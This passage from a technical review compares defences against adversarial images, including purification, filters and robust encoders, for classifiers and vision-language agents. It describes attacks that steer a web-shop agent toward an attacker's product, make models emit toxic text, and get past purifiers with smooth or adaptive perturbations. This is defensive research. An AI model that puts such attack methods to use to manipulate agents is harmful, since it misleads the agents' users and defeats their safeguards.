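Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to avoid such a list by training against any change that people would not notice. They estimated visibility with LPIPS, a distance based on a neural network's internal responses. Both pictures go through the network, and $\phi$ collects the normalised outputs of its layers:

$$d(x_1, x_2) = \|\phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2)\|_2$$

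A slight warp can change many pixel values a lot but the network's internal responses only a little, so its LPIPS distance can be small even when its l2 distance is large. In a study with online participants, LPIPS distances agreed well with people's judgements of how visible seven kinds of perturbation were.

The attack looks for a wrong answer and pays a penalty only when the distance exceeds a limit $\epsilon$:

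$$\max_{\tilde{x}}\; L(f(\tilde{x}), y) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; d(\tilde{x}, x) - \epsilon\big)$$

The attack adjusts $\lambda$ until it finds a picture within the limit. Perceptual adversarial training uses a faster version of this search to make its training pictures.

On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet, Laidlaw's team measured union accuracy against l-infinity, l2, warping, recolouring and JPEG-based attacks. Union accuracy was 0.5% after l-infinity training, 12.3% after l2 training and 32.5% after perceptual training, which used none of the five attacks.

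This breadth makes the network less robust to each attack than a network trained on that attack alone. In Nie's table, perceptual training scores 18.8 points below l-infinity training on l-infinity attacks, 12.9 below l2 training on l2 attacks and 7.5 below warping training on warping. It also has the lowest clean accuracy. At full strength, the perceptual attack reduced the accuracy of the most robust ImageNet-100 classifier in the study to 2.4%. Perceptual training does not cover patches, because people can see them even when they do not hide the object.

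### Why smooth changes survive purification

DiffPure's noise mostly averages out over an area, falling to about 4 brightness steps over a square of 100 pixels. If an attacker brightens the whole square by 20 steps, the change is more than four times as large as the averaged noise.

Averaging is only part of the explanation, because a fine chequerboard of the same strength is just as detectable to someone who knows its exact pattern and can add up the squares with matching signs. The two differ because the denoiser suppresses static much more than natural-looking variation. By the earlier bell-curve estimates, it might reduce a smooth change of 8 steps to about 7, and a static-like one to less than 1.

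Kassis and colleagues built an attack that exploits this. It adds a change $\delta$ to the picture, then passes the result through a chain of adjustable filters. These filters have separate weights for every pixel, unlike an ordinary blur, which uses the same weights everywhere. The attack can therefore smooth heavily where people are unlikely to notice and lightly elsewhere. The filters initially leave the picture unchanged. The attack then adjusts $\delta$ and all the weights together to cause a wrong answer, with a penalty whenever the LPIPS distance from the original exceeds 0.05. It discards any result that still exceeds this limit.

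The table shows majority-vote accuracy over 128 purifications per image on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet. The pixel attack is AutoAttack at the usual l-infinity budgets.

| Purifier and classifier | No attack | Pixel attack | Low-frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DiffPure, WideResNet-70-16 | 92.19% | 47.72% | 3.13% |
| CIFAR-10, GDMP, WideResNet-70-16 | 92.19% | 32.81% | 0.39% |
| ImageNet, DiffPure, WideResNet-50-2 | 77.02% | 29.69% | 0.00% |
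| ImageNet, DiffPure, DeiT-S | 77.34% | 32.81% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, GDMP, DeiT-S | 75.00% | 32.83% | 0.39% |

With 256 test pictures, 0.39% is a single picture. DiffPure with an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier did no better, at 0.78%.

This attack limits the visibility of its changes instead of their norm, and a defender might object that this breaks the usual rules. Kassis and colleagues reply that StAdv has no norm limit either, and that researchers have long used it to test purifiers, including in the original DiffPure paper. They took the 0.05 threshold from earlier work that had found such changes inconspicuous, and they show example pictures.

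That is a good answer for anyone worried about real attackers, who have no reason to stay within a norm limit. But the low-frequency attack has a smoother pattern than the pixel attack and is also not restricted to 8/255, and the experiments do not show how much each advantage contributes. The claim that people won't notice the changes also depends on LPIPS, a neural network that the attack optimises against. Laidlaw's study supports LPIPS in general but did not include this attack.

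Fixed filters have also done badly against attacks that include smooth changes. Lin and colleagues tested defences on web pages and took the worst result from a pixel attack, a low-frequency attack and an attack unaware of the defence. Accuracy was 8.3% with JPEG compression at quality 60 and 12.1% with added random noise.

### Colour changes

A tint over the whole picture is an extreme case of a smooth change. DiffPure's noise falls to about 1.3 brightness steps when averaged over the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 picture, so a tint of 10 steps remains obvious. Photographs naturally vary in tint, so the diffusion model is unlikely to remove it. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that diffusion models are sensitive to colour and that DiffPure cannot defend against colour-related corruptions, but give no accuracy figure.

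Perceptual training offers some protection. Its 32.5% union accuracy on ImageNet-100 is measured over attacks that include recolouring, so its accuracy under that recolouring attack alone must be at least 32.5%.

### Modelling the distortion directly

NAPPure, the purifier that Nan's team developed, tries to work out how the attacker distorted the picture. Given an attacked picture $x_a$, it searches for a clean picture $x$ and settings $v$ that together explain it:

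$$\min_{x,\,v}\; \mathbb{E}\,\|D(x + \sigma n) - x\|_2^2 + \lambda_1\,\varphi(v) + \lambda_2\,\|x_a - T(x, v)\|_2^2$$

$D$ is a diffusion model's denoiser and $n$ is random noise. The first term is small when the candidate picture looks natural. The second term penalises extreme distortions, and $\varphi$ measures how far the settings are from "no distortion". The third term requires the candidate, once distorted, to match the picture that arrived.

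The search goes like this:

1. Start with the attacked picture as the candidate and assume no distortion.
2. Add noise to the candidate, denoise it and compute the loss.
3. Adjust the candidate to lower the loss.
4. Adjust the distortion settings to lower the loss.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, usually 500 times, then classify the candidate.

For a blurred road sign, the method searches for a sharp image and blur weights that together reproduce the blurred picture. A patch's position and size have no useful gradient, so Nan and colleagues train a small network to approximate the patch transformation.

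They tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a dataset of 43 kinds of German traffic sign. The table gives robust accuracy. In the "type known" column, the defender knows which kind of distortion to look for. In the last column, the method has to consider additive noise, blur, patches and warping together.

| Dataset and distortion | No defence | Adversarial training on it | DiffPure | NAPPure, type known | NAPPure, four types |
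|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs, blur | 57.42% | 61.72% | 61.52% | 86.91% | 76.17% |
| Signs, patch | 13.67% | 19.92% | 46.29% | 74.22% | 57.23% |
| Signs, warping | 1.56% | 19.72% | 21.88% | 51.37% | 37.37% |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 9.57% | 20.11% | 59.38% | 66.40% | 60.54% |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 10.74% | 76.37% | 69.73% | 76.75% | 76.37% |
| CIFAR-10, warping | 0.00% | 14.25% | 23.06% | 48.24% | 25.39% |

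The gains are largest on traffic signs, perhaps because clear shapes matter more there. On CIFAR-10, much of NAPPure's advantage against warping depends on knowing the distortion type, and without that knowledge it beats DiffPure by only 2.3 points. The warping version also lowers accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 96.68% to 84.38%. On 512 ImageNet images, NAPPure reached 21.48% accuracy against warping and DiffPure 7.81%, but the two scored almost the same against blur.

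Considering all four distortion types helps when an attacker combines them. When weaker forms of all four distorted the same traffic sign, accuracy was 54.49% with the four-type version, 37.10% with a simpler combination of the same transformations and 30.00% with DiffPure.

These figures are useful mainly for comparing methods within the study. DiffPure keeps 79.10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under the study's attack, far more than under stronger attacks, so the other purification figures are probably too high as well. The adversarial training baseline is weak, with 35.35% accuracy at the same budget, which is lower than even Mądry's 2017 network. The test patch is always at the centre of the image, close to where NAPPure starts its search.

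Tuning is another difficulty. For warped signs, accuracy on validation images ranged from 4% to 57% depending on the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, which Nan and colleagues chose using attacked examples. Longer searches can also make the result worse. Against patches on signs, accuracy rose from 72.26% after 200 rounds to 74.22% after 500, then fell to 60.74% after 1,000, possibly because the search had overfitted the distortion settings. A 500-round search takes roughly ten times as much computation as DiffPure on CIFAR-10.

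A simpler filter can sometimes limit a patch attack, as JPEG did in the *DRIFT* tests on robot-control models.

### Changing the waves in a picture

A Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude $M$, which is its strength, and a phase $\theta$, which determines where its peaks fall. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, tested attacks that change these directly:

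$$x' = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(M\,\delta_{\text{mag}} \cdot e^{i(\theta + \delta_{\text{phase}})}\big) + \delta_{\text{pixel}}$$

The attack can change magnitudes, phases, pixel values or all three, while keeping the l2 distance from the original small. Most of the change was in fine patterns when the target was a ResNet-50, and in medium and smooth patterns when it was ViT-B or Swin-B, both transformers.

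When the attack altered both magnitude and phase, a ResNet-50 with purification reached 66.61% accuracy on ImageNet, while an adversarially trained ResNet-50 reached 41.02%. For ViT-B, the figures were 73.44% with purification and 63.67% with adversarial training. Purification seems to handle even the smoother changes well here, unlike in Kassis's results.

But the attack's objective includes only the classifier, so the perturbations were not optimised to survive purification. The attack also heavily penalises l2 distance, which favours small changes that purification can more easily undo. Amerehi and Healy's results are therefore good evidence of robustness to attackers who do not know about the purifier, but not to those who do.

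### Pictures that never had a clean version

An unrestricted attack can use a generative model to create a new picture that a person would label correctly but the classifier would not. A purifier then has no original picture to recover. If the generator is itself a diffusion model, its output may already fit the distribution learned by the purifier's diffusion model.

*Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* tests this with AdvDiff, which steers a diffusion model towards images that the classifier gets wrong. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 21.56% with DiffPure and between 23% and 27% with the other three diffusion purifiers. An averaging filter followed by super-resolution reached 33.97%, or 37.66% after fine-tuning. On ImageNet, the combination of filter and super-resolution reached 42.21%, compared with 24.82% for DiffPure.

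Purifiers did much better against DiffAttack, which alters a real photograph's representation inside a diffusion model. (An unrelated attack on purifiers has the same name.) DiffPure kept 59.15% accuracy on ImageNet, and the filter with super-resolution kept 65.51%. The filter's advantage may not last against an attacker who knows the defence and can restore the gradients it blocks.

### Measured accuracy by distortion

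The table gives robust accuracy for each family of defence, on CIFAR-10 unless it names another dataset. The attacks vary in strength and in what the attacker knows, so small differences in accuracy mean little. "Not measured" marks combinations that have no separate figure in these studies.

| Distortion | Fixed filter | Adversarial training on other attacks | Adversarial training on this distortion | DiffPure | NAPPure, type known |
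|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warping | not measured | 4.8% (l-infinity), 46.4% (perceptual) | 14.3% to 53.9% | 23.1% to 55.0% | 48.2% |
| Blur | not measured | not measured | 20.1% | 59.4% | 66.4% |
| Colour change | not measured | at least 32.5% (perceptual, ImageNet-100) | not measured | not measured | not measured |
| Patch | attack succeeds 28.7% of the time (JPEG, robot control) | not measured | 76.4% | 69.7% | 76.8% |
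| Smooth change | at least 8.3% (JPEG, web pages) | 0.8% (behind DiffPure) | not measured | 2.7% to 3.1% (majority vote) | not measured |
| Wave magnitude and phase | not measured | 41.0% (ImageNet) | not measured | 66.6% (ImageNet, attacker unaware) | not measured |
| Generated picture | not measured | not measured | not measured | 21.6% | not measured |

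## Large images, text and AI agents

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures in words, and AI agents built on them read web pages and act on what they find. Their inputs are full-size photographs and whole pages, and the right answer often depends on one small part, such as the fine print on a label. That print is unreadable in a picture 32 pixels wide, though a frog is still recognisable at that size.

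A vision-language model usually combines a vision encoder, which turns the picture into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent its content), with a language model, which reads the embeddings together with the question. An attacker can compute gradients through both. Many of these models are public, so anyone who supplies a photograph to a web page can prepare a perturbation using their own copy of the model.

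### A web shop with five products

In a November 2026 study, Lin and colleagues used two tasks to test purifiers and simple filters placed in front of an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, a public vision-language model.

In the web shop, the agent sees a page of 960 by 540 pixels with five products, each with a photograph of 176 by 176 pixels, a number, a price and a rating. A search box names a product, and the agent picks one of the five by its number. The attacker controls the photograph of one wrong product and wants the agent to choose that product. The l-infinity budget is 64/255, eight times the usual CIFAR-10 limit, so people can see the perturbation, but two annotators recognised the perturbed products at least as accurately as clean ones.

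The other task, TextVQA, consists of questions about photographs that contain text, such as what a sign says. Here the attacker can change every pixel in the photograph by up to 8/255.

The main results come from 250 TextVQA questions, 200 clean shop pages and 60 attacked ones. Lin's team then repeated the most important comparisons on held-out data, with up to 1,000 questions, 200 clean pages and 273 attacked pages.

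Most of the attacks are grey-box. For each shop page, the team prepared five smooth, low-frequency perturbations and three "web-hardened" ones, optimised to survive the compression, rescaling, noise and blur that a photograph may undergo on a website. Without a defence, at least one of the eight perturbations made the agent choose the attacker's product on 43 of the 60 pages.

### What resizing and voting do to clean accuracy

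The diffusion model in these purifiers works on images of 256 by 256 pixels. The official code for Divide and Conquer, which adds more noise where the model responds most strongly, scales every input to that size. Scaling a shop page this way shrinks each product photograph to about 47 by 83 pixels. A letter 20 pixels wide in a photograph 1,024 pixels wide shrinks to 5 pixels.

The alternative is to keep the picture at its native resolution and purify it in overlapping tiles of 256 by 256 pixels, blending the edges. A shop page takes 15 tiles. The table shows the drop in performance on clean images in percentage points, with held-out results in brackets.

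| Purifier | TextVQA | Web shop |
|---|---|---|
| Divide and Conquer, four steps, resized | 35.7 (41.5) | 16.5 (17.3) |
| Divide and Conquer, four steps, native | 4.0 (5.9) | 3.0 (1.0) |
| Divide and Conquer, 200 steps, native | 11.4 (11.4) | 3.0 (0.5) |
| SSNI, native | 2.8 (2.1) | 2.5 (0.0) |
| DiffCAP, native | −0.8 (−0.1) | 1.0 (0.0) |

Resolution accounts for only part of the gap between 35.7 and 4.0 points. On TextVQA, the resized version took the most common of eight answers and the native four-step version the most common of 20. When Lin and colleagues averaged the scores of four separate purifications without a vote, the native version lost 10.8 points on clean images, so voting reduced its loss by about seven points. Resizing was still far worse, since it lost 35.7 points even with a vote.

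As on CIFAR-10, voting helps because each run loses different details. The 200-step version was scored on TextVQA without voting, which explains why it looks worse than the four-step one. When both were scored the same way, they differed by only 0.6 points.

The small loss of clean performance on text did not carry over to a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Resizing lowered clean performance by 58.8 points, 32.3 more than the native four-step version did, so the native version must have lowered it by about 26 points. SSNI and DiffCAP still lowered it by about two points or less. A defender who changes the model behind a purifier therefore has to measure the loss again.

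### Purification against simple filters

Any filter can look more robust if it damages clean inputs more, so Lin and colleagues compared defences at matched losses of clean accuracy. For each type of filter, they used the setting that lost the most clean accuracy without exceeding the four-step purifier's loss of 3.0 points. The table gives robust accuracy on the shop pages against attackers who did not know the defence.

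| Defence | Clean cost | Web-hardened attacks | All eight attacks | All eight, held-out pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 44.0% |
| Bit depth of 3 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 36.7% | 39.2% |
| Random noise, 8 brightness steps | 2.5 | 33.8% | 30.0% | 42.7% |
| Divide and Conquer, four steps | 3.0 | 85.0% | 87.5% | 83.2% |
| SSNI | 2.5 | 56.7% | 56.7% | 57.1% |
| DiffCAP | 1.0 | 31.7% | 30.0% | 39.2% |

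The four-step purifier beat the best matched filter by 45 points against web-hardened attacks, with a 95% interval of 31 to 56 points. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the gap was 50 points. (The purifier's accuracy should not be higher against all eight attacks than against three of them. The small difference probably comes from its random noise.)

Heavier compression narrows the gap. JPEG at quality 10 kept 68.3% accuracy but lowered accuracy on clean images by 7.5 points. A website's own image processing also helps the defender. When the team halved the size of each perturbed photograph, compressed it and enlarged it again, the low-frequency attacks succeeded on 2 pages instead of 41, though the web-hardened attacks still succeeded on 31. With this processing, the purifier kept 90.8% accuracy and the best matched filter kept 68.3%.

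The product photographs and the diffusion model's training data both came from ImageNet, which gave the purifier an advantage it might not have in a real shop. Purification may remove more detail from ordinary product photographs, charts and screenshots.

Filters also did badly in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026), which attacks shopping agents at a budget of 16/255. The attack still succeeded more than 75% of the time after JPEG compression at quality 75, a slight blur or moderate noise was applied to every product picture. Stronger noise reduced the success rate to 45.7% but also lowered clean accuracy to 58.5%.

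At 8/255, Lin's team attacked 126 TextVQA photographs that the undefended agent had mostly answered correctly. Accuracy was 22.8% without a defence, 60.6% with DiffCAP, 84.7% with SSNI and 87.6% with the four-step purifier. With JPEG at quality 20, it was 66.9% when the attacker had prepared only for qualities of 60 and above. Adding a perturbation prepared for qualities down to 10 lowered this to 57.1%, so JPEG's protection depended partly on the attacker guessing the wrong quality setting.

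### When the attacker knows the defence

Lin and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, optimised for the exact shop page the agent would see. They tried one pixel-level and one low-frequency perturbation on each page, and also included the best grey-box perturbation in the score.

| Defence | Clean cost | Attacker unaware | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
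| Random noise, 16 brightness steps | 3.4 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Purification at a fixed noise level of 0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Divide and Conquer, four steps | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| The same, with more noise outside the mask | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% |

On a subset of 20 pages, SSNI fell from 45% to 30% and DiffCAP from 25% to 10%.

The purifier kept much more accuracy than the filters, but 57.5% is an upper bound, as Lin and colleagues stress. The attack ran for only 60 steps and averaged over two draws of noise per step, which is a weak test for a randomised defence. In Liu's tests on CIFAR-10, a longer attack with more draws lowered DiffPure's accuracy by another seven points. The sample was also only 60 pages, so sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from 45% to 70%.

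The study's checks are inconclusive about whether a longer attack would do more damage. Tripling the number of attack steps on 20 pages, with a restart, lowered the four-step purifier's accuracy by only 2.5 points. But its accuracy on those pages started at 97.5%, compared with 57.5% on all 60, so the check mostly covers cases in which the attack was failing. The same extension lowered the fixed-noise purifier's accuracy by 15 points.

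The last row of the table shows the most promising result. Raising the final noise level outside the mask from 0.2 to 0.3 lowered clean accuracy by another 2.3 points and raised accuracy under the adaptive attack by 23 points. But more noise also makes the purifier harder to attack with only two draws per step, so part of that gain may disappear under a more thorough attack.

### Why estimating the perturbation added nothing

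Divide and Conquer estimates where the perturbation matters, and SSNI estimates how strong it is. On the shop pages, neither method beat adding the same noise everywhere.

The mask in Divide and Conquer covers the 15% of the page to which the vision encoder responds most strongly. The noise level is 0.4 inside the mask and 0.2 elsewhere. Accuracy under grey-box attacks was 87.5% with the mask and 84.2% without it, a difference within the margin of error. On the held-out pages, the gap was 1.6 points, with an interval from −0.7 to 4.0. Extending the mask to the whole page lowered clean accuracy by a further 8.5 points and did not improve robustness.

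SSNI looks for pictures that seem improbable, but a smooth perturbation looks like ordinary picture content. SSNI's estimated noise level for the photograph was about 0.078 on clean pages and rose by less than 0.001 under a low-frequency attack. A fixed level of 0.175 had the same clean accuracy as SSNI and kept 75.0% under attack, compared with SSNI's 56.7%. SSNI's estimates were too low, but they still worked better than a fixed level equal to their average of 0.048, which kept only 33.3%. DiffCAP uses the picture's embeddings to decide when to stop adding noise, and none of the five versions of its rule kept more than 35%.

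Another way to save clean accuracy would be to leave the unimportant parts of the page alone. Lin and colleagues found that there was almost nothing to save, because the agent's decision, the attacker's opportunity and the purifier's damage all fall on the same small element:

- **The decision.** With the photograph of the requested product blanked out, the agent's accuracy fell to 21%, about chance with five products. With another product's photograph blanked out, it was 93.5%.
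- **The attack.** Perturbing only the strokes of the text changed the answer on 64% of TextVQA photographs. Perturbing an equal area elsewhere did so on 5%. The text attack ran for longer, but with equal effort it still did better by 38 points.
- **The damage.** Purifying only the product photographs cost as much clean accuracy as purifying the whole page, within the margin of error. Purifying everything except the photographs cost 0.8 points.

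Four-step purification also left a median of 91% of the smooth perturbations' energy in the photograph. The grey-box versions still failed, perhaps because they were fragile. They also failed after ordinary web processing, which suggests the same. An attacker who optimises through the purifier can correct for this fragility.

The study tests single decisions, whereas a real agent makes many in a row. If a purifier spoils 3% of decisions, and the errors are independent and never corrected, it will spoil about 46% of tasks that take 20 decisions. An agent that corrects its mistakes would do better. Both models are from the Qwen family, and the study runs the adaptive attack on only one of them.

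### DiffCAP and DiffPure-VLM

*Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DiffCAP, which adds noise to a picture a little at a time and computes the picture's embedding after each addition. When two consecutive embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, DiffCAP stops adding noise and denoises the picture. The threshold comes from 100 pairs of clean and attacked pictures, and is the average similarity at the point where the two groups become statistically indistinguishable.

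Fu and colleagues also prove that enough noise restores the correct class. Their proof applies the smoothing guarantee described earlier, and requires noise with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma > \frac{2\,\|\delta\|_2}{\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)}$$

where $p_1$ is the probability that the model gives the correct class on a noisy clean picture and $p_2$ is the probability of the runner-up. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a perturbation of 2/255 can have an l2 size of about 3.0. Even with $p_1$ at 99% and $p_2$ at 1%, the noise would need a standard deviation of 1.3 times the full brightness range, and no model is 99% accurate on such pictures. The theorem therefore does not explain the results at the much lower noise levels that DiffCAP uses.

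DiffCAP's adaptive test is weak too. The attack treats the purifier as the identity function when computing gradients, and it uses only 50 steps and three noise draws on 100 pictures per dataset. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the defended model's accuracy on TextVQA was 21.7%, compared with 25.1% on clean pictures. However, the non-adaptive attack in the same experiment left an undefended model with 7.4% accuracy, while the attack in the main experiments reduced it to zero at half that budget.

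*Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffPure-VLM, a defence against pictures perturbed to make a model produce toxic text. Light purification leaves a residue of the perturbation that resembles Gaussian noise, and noise alone makes some models less safe. On MiniGPT-4, 34.8% of responses were toxic with a clean picture, 44.1% with random noise added and 67.2% with an adversarial perturbation of 64/255. Purification reduced the last figure to 44.5%, about the same as with random noise.

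The second half of the defence therefore trains the vision encoder to tolerate noise. The training set has 2,000 safety examples and 4,467 general ones, with noise added to most of the pictures. Training takes about three hours on one A100 GPU. The table shows the share of the retrained models' responses that were toxic at a budget of 32/255.

| Model | Clean picture | Attacked | Attacked, then purified |
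|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 29.9% | 70.6% | 33.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 43.6% | 62.5% | 43.9% |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 16.0% | 53.7% | 13.6% |

Retraining alone, without the purifier, lowered a general helpfulness score from 59.9 to 56.2 on InternVL2 and from 33.0 to 30.3 on LLaVA. The perturbations targeted the model without the purifier, so the results against them are again grey-box. DiffPure-VLM also resizes its input to 256 by 256 pixels, which makes it a poor choice for an agent that has to read text.

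### Adversarially trained vision encoders

Retraining a whole vision-language model to resist attacks takes a lot of computation. Most defenders instead retrain only the vision encoder, often the public model CLIP, and reconnect it to the same language model. This is difficult because the language model was trained to use the encoder's original embeddings.

TeCoA, an early method, trains the encoder to match attacked pictures with the names of their classes. FARE, introduced in *Robust CLIP* (2024), uses no labels. It trains the new encoder $F_\theta$ to give an attacked picture the embedding that the original encoder gave the clean one:

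$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\|F_\theta(x+\delta) - F_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

After training at 4/255, FARE moved the embeddings of clean ImageNet pictures by an average squared distance of 47.6, compared with 292.7 for TeCoA. With FARE, the language model therefore receives embeddings much closer to those it was trained on.

*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a training term that pulls each attacked picture towards its own caption and away from the most similar wrong one. At 2/255, this method, DAFT, averaged 30.1% accuracy on four question-answering datasets, compared with 29.0% for FARE. It did not improve on FARE on TextVQA, which asks questions about text in pictures. On clean pictures, LLaVA's accuracy was 45.3% with its original encoder,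 26.4% with FARE and 25.2% with DAFT. At 4/255, it was 9.4% with FARE and 8.7% with DAFT.

Dropping the requirement to match CLIP produced much larger gains. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, used encoders adversarially trained on web-scale collections of pictures and captions, then trained LLaVA to use their embeddings. The table gives accuracy on 500 TextVQA questions, with results under a stronger series of attacks in the last column.

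| Vision encoder | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 42.9% | 6.2% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 31.0% | 15.5% | 5.7% |
| ViT-B/16, adversarially trained on ImageNet | 9.8% | 7.5% | 1.2% |
| AdvXL-H, web-scale training, then ImageNet | 21.0% | 14.9% | 8.1% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, web-scale training only | 39.0% | 29.5% | 16.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-H, web-scale training only | 42.3% | 32.1% | 17.8% |

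With the largest encoder, the loss of accuracy on unattacked images of text almost disappeared. Further training on ImageNet halved the model's ability to read, probably because telling ImageNet's classes apart seldom requires reading. Robustness on text is still low. In an example from *Robust-LLaVA* (2025), an earlier paper on large robust encoders, the captions for the original and attacked pictures both mention a clock, but the word on it changes from "Kirkland" to "Kestrel".

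The rest of the model can also go through adversarial training, as *Double Visual Defense* (2025) proposes. Malik and colleagues found that this works only with a robust encoder. With AdvXLCLIP-L, it raised average question-answering accuracy under the stronger attack from 25.9% to 30.2% and lowered clean accuracy from 51.9% to 49.4%. With ordinary CLIP, it lowered clean accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5%, and accuracy under attack was zero. They also got better results by leaving the robust encoder's weights unchanged during this stage.

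### All three families on the same questions

None of these studies compares preprocessing, adversarial training and purification on one agent task. Lin's team left out robust encoders. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) tests defences on eight vision-language models, but not adversarial training, because of limited resources. It reports that DiffPure lowered the average success rate of its attack from 43.25% to 25.83%, while bit-depth reduction lowered it only to 41.95%.

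The closest comparison is by Fu and colleagues, who tested all three types of defence on questions about pictures. The table gives the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B on TextVQA and on VQAv2, a dataset of more general questions. JPEG-DL is a version of JPEG with trainable settings.

| Defence | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 0.0% | 74.5% | 0.0% |
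| JPEG-DL | 34.6% | 21.1% | 68.8% | 45.8% |
| TeCoA | 20.7% | 9.3% | 63.2% | 31.7% |
| FARE | 27.6% | 10.9% | 68.3% | 30.5% |
| DiffPure | 20.9% | 22.2% | 67.3% | 66.0% |
| DiffCAP | 28.3% | 28.9% | 70.3% | 68.5% |

Almost every defence harms performance most on tasks that require reading text in images. DiffPure reduces the model's clean accuracy by about a tenth on general questions and by over two-fifths on TextVQA. Under attack, JPEG-DL is nearly as accurate as DiffPure on TextVQA.

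The ranking under attack favours filters and purifiers, because the attacker did not know about them. A robust encoder is part of the model, so the attack on TeCoA and FARE used their gradients. The table also predates the web-scale encoders, which kept about 30% accuracy on TextVQA at 4/255 in Malik's tests, where the attacker had full knowledge of the model. DiffCAP's accuracy was similar against an attacker who did not know about it, although the two studies used different samples and attacks. A fair test on an agent would need a web-scale encoder that reads pages at native resolution, whereas Malik's comparison used images of 336 by 336 pixels.
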